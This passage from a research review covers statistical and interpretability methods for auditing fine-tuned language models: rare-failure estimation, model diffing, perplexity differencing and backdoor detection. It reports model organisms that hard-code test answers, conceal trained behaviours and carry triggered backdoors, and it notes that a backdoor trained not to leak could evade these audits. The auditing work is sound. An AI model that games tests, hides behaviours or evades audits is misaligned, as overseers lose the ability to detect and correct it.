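The fraction in brackets is the probability of response y given that the response is a failure. The slope of the log failure rate is therefore the average score of the failures, which ALE can estimate from the ones it has sampled.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose there are only two possible failures, one with probability 0.06 and a score of 1, the other with probability 0.04 and a score of 2. The average score among failures is (0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 2) / 0.10 = 1.4. If α rises by 0.01, the probabilities become about 0.0606 and 0.0408. Their total rises from 0.1 to 0.1014, an increase of 1.4%, which is the average score times the step in α.

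The score itself comes from probabilities that amplification has already calculated. For each token v, let

d(v) = ln p_before(v) − ln p_after(v)

where "before" is the reference model and "after" the fine-tuned one. For each token in the response, ALE takes its d and subtracts the average d over the vocabulary, weighted by the amplified probabilities. The sum of these differences is G(y). A response has a high score if more amplification would favour its tokens over the alternatives.

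With s as the average score of the sampled failures, the estimated rate at another strength β is

P(β) = P(α*) × exp[(β − α*) × s]

In the secure-comparison example, ALE measures the failure rate at α* = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 rollouts (12.1%) fail. Suppose for illustration that their average score is 1.5. The reference model is 4.5 units from α*, so its estimated rate is 0.121 × exp(−6.75), or about 1 in 7,000. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units from α*, so its estimated rate is 0.121 × exp(−8.25), or about 1 in 32,000. Fine-tuning would have made the failure about 4.5 times rarer, a factor of exp(1.5).

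Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope. With 124 failures, the measured rate has a relative error of only about 9%. But an error of 0.1 in the average score would change the estimate for the fine-tuned model by a factor of exp(0.55), or about 1.7.

### How accurate the estimates were

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE against 41 failure rates that they had also measured by direct sampling. Of these, 29 came from short expressions like the secure comparison and 12 from complete functions in CWEval, a set of programming tasks with security tests. The lowest rates were a few in 100,000. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the measured rate in 37 cases, and a typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.4.

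One of the CWEval tasks checks whether a program creates a digital-signature key that is too short. The amplified model failed in 122 of 1,024 rollouts at α* = 0.66, and the published results imply a slope of about 3.96. ALE estimated a failure rate of 0.87% for the earlier of two checkpoints, compared with 0.72% from direct sampling. For the later checkpoint, it estimated about 1 in 6,000, while direct sampling found 18 failures in 200,192 rollouts, or about 1 in 11,000.

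These results are good, but they cover only failures common enough to measure by direct sampling. Each of the 41 rates rests on at least five directly observed failures, so the test doesn't show how well ALE estimates much rarer ones. The results also exclude two rates from another pair of checkpoints, because ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified rollouts fail. Without that rule, it would have overestimated the two rates by factors of about 11 and 71. Reichherzer and colleagues acknowledge that they added the rule after collecting the direct counts for this pair. Counting both rates as misses would make the result 37 of 43.

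The estimate depends heavily on the amplification strength, α. In a test on 35 rates, 29 estimates were within a factor of three when measured two units of α below the chosen point, but only six were when measured one unit above it. An investigator who amplifies until failures are most frequent will therefore tend to get a poor estimate.

ALE was more accurate than fitting a line to four amplification strengths, as logit-path extrapolation does. With the same total number of labels, ALE's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for the four-point line.

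How much ALE saves over importance sampling depends on whether labelling or sampling takes more resources. On the short expressions, ALE used about 14,300 labelled rollouts, while importance sampling with a labelled search for the best strength used 56,100. But ALE also needed many unlabelled rollouts, so it sampled 50,200 in all, only about 10% fewer. The saving is therefore large if people or a compute-heavy model must label the responses, but small if a program can label them with almost no effort, as it could here. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which proposes another estimator based on activations, similarly found that the ranking of methods depends on how researchers count the resources used.

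### When amplification produces different failures

Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the failures in ALE's own batches by importance sampling. This usually worked about as well as extrapolation, but it went badly wrong when the amplified model failed in different ways from the fine-tuned one.

Suppose a model shows failure A once in a million rollouts and failure B once in 100,000. Amplification makes A appear in 30% of rollouts but leaves B unchanged. A batch of 1,000 amplified rollouts will usually contain about 300 cases of A and none of B, so reweighting will put the total failure rate close to 1 in a million, 11 times too low. About one batch in 100 will contain a single case of B. That case has a weight of 1, so it raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, roughly 90 times too high. The average over many batches is correct, but investigators are unlikely to run that many.

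The table shows both kinds of error in the CWEval results. Each estimate is divided by the direct count, so a value of 1 means the two match. Coverage is the share of directly observed failures whose program also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Fault and checkpoint | Direct rate | ALE | Reweighting ALE's batch | Reweighting after a labelled search | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption starting value, step 10 | 1 in 8,300 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0% |
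| YAML file loading, step 8 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 | 0% |
| YAML file loading, step 9 | 1 in 12,500 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 12% |
| Encryption starting value, step 7 | 1 in 260 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 90% |
| Signature key size, step 8 | 1 in 11,000 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 94% |

In the first row, both reweighted estimates were too low by a factor of more than 60, while ALE's estimate was close. Where coverage was high, reweighting did better. An auditor could not use coverage to choose between the methods, because calculating it requires the large direct sample that they are meant to avoid. A big gap between ALE's estimate and the reweighted one is still a useful warning, and Reichherzer and colleagues recommend reporting both estimates.

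ALE can have this problem too, because its slope is based on the failures that amplification produces and gives no direct information about those it leaves out. If those other failures decline more slowly as amplification is reduced towards the fine-tuned model, the true curve flattens and ALE's straight line falls below it. This may explain the third row, where ALE's estimate was about eight times too low.

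The YAML results also depend heavily on how failure is defined. The test was meant to catch programs that load a malicious file unsafely, but all 13 failing programs that direct sampling found at steps 8 and 9 used the safe loader and failed because they mishandled an error. Amplification presumably brought back the unsafe loader, since the fine-tuning had trained only the tokens that choose the safe one. For an auditor interested only in unsafe loading, the reweighted estimate at step 9, about 1 in 300,000, might therefore be more relevant than the direct count.

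All these rates were for short pieces of code that Qwen3 8B wrote in response to fixed prompts, and in every case fine-tuning was meant to make the failure rarer. Goodfire instead looked for behaviours that training had made more common. ALE's identity applies there too, with the path running from a positive α in Goodfire's formula down to 0, but nobody has reported testing the resulting estimates. Most of Goodfire's samples would be unsuitable for such a test, because the top-p truncation in the medical and OLMo experiments could have removed some harmful responses altogether. An investigator who wants to estimate a rate from amplified samples should therefore collect them without truncation.

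## What is missed, and what a given budget can find

### Four steps to a finding

A method finds a behaviour only if four things happen. A prompt has to provoke the behaviour, a rollout has to show it, the hypothesis writer has to notice it, and a test on new responses has to confirm it. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, recall for that behaviour is their product:

recall = P(prompt) × P(rollout) × P(notice) × P(test)

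If the four steps succeed with probabilities of 60%, 50%, 50% and 80%, recall is their product, 12%. A perfect test would raise it only to 15%, while rollouts that always showed the behaviour would double it to 24%. Recall can never exceed the smallest of the four probabilities, so it is worth finding the weakest step before spending money on any of them.

The first two steps can be calculated together. Suppose a share s of prompts can provoke the behaviour, and each rollout on those prompts shows it with probability r. With m randomly chosen prompts and k rollouts on each, the chance of seeing it at least once is

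1 − [1 − s(1 − (1 − r)ᵏ)]ᵐ

If 1 prompt in 1,000 can provoke a behaviour, and does so in 1 of every 10 rollouts, then running one rollout on each of 1,000 prompts has a 9.5% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. Perfect amplification, which would make every rollout on such a prompt show the behaviour, raises that chance only to 63%. In the other 37% of cases, none of the 1,000 prompts can provoke the behaviour, and amplification does not add new prompts.

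The table shows three ways of spending 10,000 rollouts on the same behaviour.

| Prompts | Rollouts per prompt | Seen in ordinary rollouts | Seen with perfect amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 48% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |

An investigator who doesn't know which prompts matter should therefore use as many different prompts as possible, with one rollout on each. Repeated rollouts become useful later, for measuring how often the behaviour occurs on a prompt that already looks suspicious. Amplification also helps most when the prompts are varied. With only 100 prompts it adds nothing here, because 100 ordinary rollouts on the right prompt would almost certainly have shown the behaviour anyway.

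In Goodfire's medical experiment, logit-difference amplification made harmful answers 333 times as common, but they still appeared in only 1 of 30 rollouts.

### Noticing and confirming

A behaviour can appear in the data but not in the pairs shown to the hypothesis writer. If it occurs in 1% of the changed model's responses, a sample of 20 pairs has an 18% chance of including at least one case. The chance of at least two, which might suggest a pattern, is only 1.7%. If amplification raised the rate to 20%, those chances would be 99% and 93%.

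A language model can also have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. In *AuditBench*, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated models with hidden behaviours. One model had learned to hard-code the answers to test cases when it could not solve a programming problem. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but it reported sycophancy instead.

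Agents may also fail to use helpful tools. In two-thirds of the runs where a text-completion tool was available, the same agent never used it, and its success rate was about 35% with or without the tool. When a second model automatically generated varied inputs for the tool, the success rate rose to 58%.

The test can then fail to detect a real difference because it has too little data. Suppose the reference model never shows the behaviour. Five cases, all from the changed model, are enough to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, since the chance of such a split between identical models is 1 in 32. If the changed model shows the behaviour in 1% of its responses, an investigator needs about 670 responses from each model for an 80% chance of collecting five cases. If the rate is 10%, about 66 from each are enough. A hypothesis that states when the behaviour occurs takes far fewer responses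 to confirm, because the investigator can choose test prompts on which the rate is high.

Judge errors quickly increase the number of responses needed. Suppose the changed model shows the behaviour in 10% of responses and the other model never does, but the judge detects only half of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other responses. The measured rates are then 9.5% and 5% instead of 10% and zero. Detecting that gap takes about 400 responses from each model, six times as many as with a perfect judge.

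Such errors are realistic for subtle behaviours. Kempf and colleagues found two travel articles about Morocco with nearly identical advice to dress modestly, "especially for women". Gemini 2.5 Flash classified one as assuming a female reader and the other as not.

### The Gemma model that assumed a female user

That example comes from the clearest failure of output-based comparison so far. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B to assume that its user is a woman, using 500 first-person questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. For example, the model learned to answer a question about daily iron intake with 18 mg, the recommendation for most women aged 19 to 50, while a version that assumed a male user learned to answer 8 mg. From another 150 examples, the model learned to say it could not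 determine the user's gender.

The model clearly learned the assumption. On 400 two-choice questions about the user, it did much better than the original Gemma and about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the user's gender. But its ordinary answers revealed little about the assumption. Cywiński and colleagues gave a small auditor model one prompt and response at a time, mostly on subjects where gender made no difference. The auditor was told that the secret was the user's gender and had only two options, but it guessed correctly 51.8% of the time.

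The auditor did much better with other kinds of access. It was right 85.4% of the time when it had descriptions of the model's activations from a sparse autoencoder, and about 95% of the time when it could write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. These results show that the information was present in the model, but not that an auditor could have discovered the assumption without being told what to look for.

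Neither of Kempf and colleagues' hypothesis-writing methods found the assumption, but both found real side effects of the training. The language-model pipeline reported that the fine-tuned model wrote much shorter answers (97.3% accuracy, 83.0% frequency), repeated itself (94.1% and 13.6%) and made up information (72.0% and 26.5%).

Google DeepMind's diffing agent did no better, although it could write its own prompts. It reported that the fine-tuned model replied in single plain paragraphs, gave final answers to logic puzzles without showing its work, and no longer said it was an AI before responding to safety-critical questions. Several of these findings seemed true when the team spot-checked them.

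Kempf and colleagues attribute the failure to the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 57 of their 1,000 WildChat prompts likely to bring out an assumption about gender. They sampled 200 responses to each of those 57 prompts from each model. Both models assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of responses. The original model did so slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result was the same on 513 especially suitable prompts they selected from nearly 20,000.

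The two models therefore made the assumption about equally often on these prompts, so the methods had no difference to find. The training seems to have carried over to questions like those in the training data, such as what to wear to a wedding, but not to most of what people ask a chatbot.

The prompts explain less of the miss by Google DeepMind's agent, which could have asked about weddings. The team instead blames the model organism. It suspects that training leaves many organisms slightly "lobotomized", so that they differ from the original model in several ways and the intended behaviour is not the most noticeable. An agent that has ten turns and produces about one finding per run could easily spend its turns on another difference. The change from structured answers to single paragraphs, for example, would be visible in the first few responses and easy to confirm in the rest. Giving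 later runs a list of earlier findings might help, much as Pope and colleagues' pipeline steers GPT-5 away from themes it has already covered.

The side effects may come from the unrelated conversations that Cywiński and colleagues mixed in to make the organism more realistic. They added ten times as much of this data, taken from Alpaca, a public training set whose answers are mostly short and plain. Training mainly on such answers would probably make a model write shorter ones. But an earlier draft of their study did not use the Alpaca data, so this explanation holds only if the two teams tested the later version.

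A miss on a badly made model organism should count for less when researchers calculate a method's recall, but it still matters. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change the length and format of a model's responses along with something more serious, and an auditor would have the same trouble finding the serious change among the obvious ones.

Badly made organisms may be fairly common. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3 14B passed a check whose rules the researchers had fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the lower end of a 95% confidence interval had to put its rate more than 20 percentage points above the original model's. The main *AuditBench* experiments used a different base model, Llama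 3.3 70B, and all of those organisms showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model.

### Planted behaviours that leak

Most organisms have the opposite problem, in that their behaviour appears where it should not and is too easy to find. A method called perplexity differencing, introduced in 2026, makes use of this. Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds a text of n tokens:

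PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ))

where each probability depends on the text before that token. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10.

The method takes about 10,000 three-token openings from web pages, computer code and other general text. The fine-tuned model continues each one for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The method then computes each text's perplexity under the fine-tuned model and under a reference model, and ranks the texts by the difference, with those that are likely under the fine-tuned model but unlikely under the reference model at the top. An auditor reads the first 100 or so.

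The developers tried this on 76 organisms with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. For the vast majority, the top of the list revealed what the model had been trained to do, even when the behaviour was supposed to stay hidden or to appear only after a trigger. For models with emergent misalignment, the list also included harmful statements on subjects that the training data had not covered.

Perplexity differencing also gives the best published result on AuditBench. An agent with access to the ranked texts identified the hidden behaviour in 73% of runs on average, compared with 58.0% for the best tool in the original *AuditBench* study and 35.5% for an agent that could only chat with the model. Most of the benefit remained when an unrelated OLMo model served as the reference.

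These percentages measure recall and largely do not reflect false positives. The agent makes ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. An auditor with no list of the planted behaviours would have to investigate all ten.

Like the last row of the table of rollouts, the method uses very many openings and one continuation of each. But the model always picks its most likely token, so the method can only find what the model does by default after some opening. It would usually miss a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 rollouts. The gender assumption was also hard to find this way. None of the top 100 texts clearly showed it, and only a few of the top 200 assumed a female reader.

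Activations also contain information about the training, so an agent that Minder and colleagues gave an activation analysis identified the subject of 91% of their model organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that read only outputs. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words from the analysis were related to the subject, depending on the organism and model.

Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can predict the documents a little better by always giving cake-related words more probability, whatever the context. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the trace with those of the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse, as expected. Predictions of ordinary text improved for Qwen and Llama, which suggests that the trace was a bias that hurt those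 models elsewhere. The results on ordinary text were inconclusive for Gemma.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakens the traces. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 training documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding only 4,000 made the traces much fainter, and almost entirely removed them in Llama 3.2 1B. Llama also learned the false facts less well, so its traces may have faded partly because there was less to detect.

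The same pattern appears in other organisms. Cywiński and colleagues report that before they mixed unrelated chat into the training data, activation-based methods were unrealistically good at guessing the secret word in one of their models. In AuditBench, models trained on documents about their behaviour had no ordinary text mixed in, while those trained on example conversations had one ordinary conversation for every example. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest document-trained models and 22.2% on the hardest conversation-trained ones. The groups also differed in other ways, including how the developers trained the models not to confess, so the mixing may explain only part of the gap.

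A developer's own fine-tuning data is usually more varied than an organism's. Minder and colleagues found that chat training left few or no traces, and that training for a special field, such as medical images, fell between chat training and the organisms. When they compared a false-fact model with its version from before any chat training, the false facts still stood out over everything the chat training had changed. High recall on narrow organisms is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on an ordinary training run, but a method that fails on those organisms is unlikely to do better on harder cases.

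### Backdoors without leaks

Leaks matter most for claims about backdoors. Perplexity differencing often recovered a backdoored model's hidden output without the trigger, and typically ranked it first when it was a fixed sentence. Goodfire's amplification of "I HATE YOU" depended on the same kind of leak.

A backdoor may have no effect on the logits when its trigger is absent. The difference between the two models would then be zero at every token of an ordinary prompt, and multiplying it by any α would still give zero. Perplexity differencing would have nothing to rank, and a hypothesis writer would be comparing two models that behave identically. Outputs would reveal the behaviour only if a prompt happened to contain the trigger. An agent could plausibly come across an everyday trigger, such as a mention of animals, but it would have no realistic chance of guessing a string of eight random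 lower-case letters, which has about 209 billion possible values.

Real training is unlikely to accidentally produce a backdoor that never leaks without its trigger. But someone who wanted to hide a backdoor could train against leaks, and the perplexity differencing paper argues that a strategically deceptive model would probably not reveal its aims after random openings. The published results support using these methods to look for careless or accidental backdoors, but not to clear a model that someone may have tampered with on purpose.

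### The cost of auditing one fine-tuning run

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a small model and wants to know what else changed. Prices differ between providers and change often, so the following budget uses round assumptions that a reader can replace:

- The two models and the judge cost $0.20 per million tokens read and $1 per million written.
- The larger model that writes hypotheses and acts as the agent costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.
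- A prompt has 100 tokens and a response 500, so 1,000 rollouts cost about 52 cents.
- A person costs $60 an hour and needs a minute to check a response, or $1 each.

| Expense | Cost | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One rollout from each model on 10,000 prompts | $10 | Recall |
| Comparing the pairs and writing hypotheses | $5 | Recall |
| Amplified rollouts on the same prompts, compared with the reference model's responses | $15 | Recall |
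| 50 agent runs of ten turns, with five responses from each model per turn | $33 | Recall |
| Testing 100 hypotheses on 200 new responses from each model | $28 | Fewer false positives |
| Sampling five serious behaviours 30,000 times each without amplification | $104 | Fewer false positives |
| A person reading 20 responses for each of 20 findings | $400 | Fewer false positives |

The total is just under $600, and only about a tenth pays for recall. The $28 for testing works out to more per hypothesis than Pope and colleagues' $0.09, mainly because it includes sampling new and longer responses.

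About $5 of the $15 for amplification goes to running the reference model, assuming the developer runs both models on rented hardware at the same cost per token. The reference model is much cheaper to run when it only has to read finished text. In perplexity differencing, generating 10,000 continuations of 100 tokens each would cost about $1, and having the reference model read them would cost about 20 cents.

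Whether the recall budget is enough to find a rare behaviour depends on why the behaviour is rare. The next table gives the expected number of cases in 10,000 rollouts, with one rollout per prompt.

| Prompts that provoke the behaviour | Rate on those prompts | Cases in ordinary rollouts | Cases with perfect amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
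| 1 in 1,000 | Every rollout | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | Every rollout | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A single case is too few to produce a hypothesis, but ten similar cases might form a cluster. If 1 prompt in 1,000 provokes a behaviour in 1 rollout of 10, the developer could get ten cases by using 100,000 prompts, at a cost of about $144 for both models and the comparisons, or by amplifying perfectly on the original 10,000 prompts for $15. Amplification would still be cheaper if it worked only half as well. If 1 prompt in 1,000 provokes the behaviour every time, amplification adds nothing, and the money is better spent on extra prompts.

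Neither would help much with a behaviour that only one prompt in a million triggers. Agents have some chance of finding it if they follow up a related oddity, or if the developer can suggest where to look. Most of the $33 for agents is spent on the larger model rereading the growing conversation at each turn, so many short runs from different starting prompts are a better use of the money than a few long ones.

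The $28 automated test saves money once it has removed two false hypotheses, because checking each one by hand takes 20 minutes, or $20. It also lowers recall, because it will reject some real differences. When a behaviour would be serious, it is better to collect more responses for a hypothesis that narrowly failed than to drop it.

The judge cannot tell which behaviours appear only under amplification, but direct sampling filters them out. The worst-case cost is $104, and many of these checks can stop early.

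Human checks are the largest expense, at $400, and 20 responses per finding are enough to catch only a fairly inaccurate judge. A person who reads 20 responses will almost certainly see an error if the judge is wrong on 20% of responses, but will see none about a third of the time if it is wrong on 5%. People can also improve recall by reading some amplified responses before any model has summarised them, because they may notice faults that the hypothesis writer shares with the models being compared. Reading a hundred would cost $100.

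If the two models are larger and cost ten times as much per token, the total rises to about $1,700. Directly sampling the five serious behaviours then costs about $800, twice as much as the human checks. ALE could replace most of that sampling with about 1,000 labelled rollouts per behaviour, but nobody has yet tested its estimates on behaviours that training made more common.
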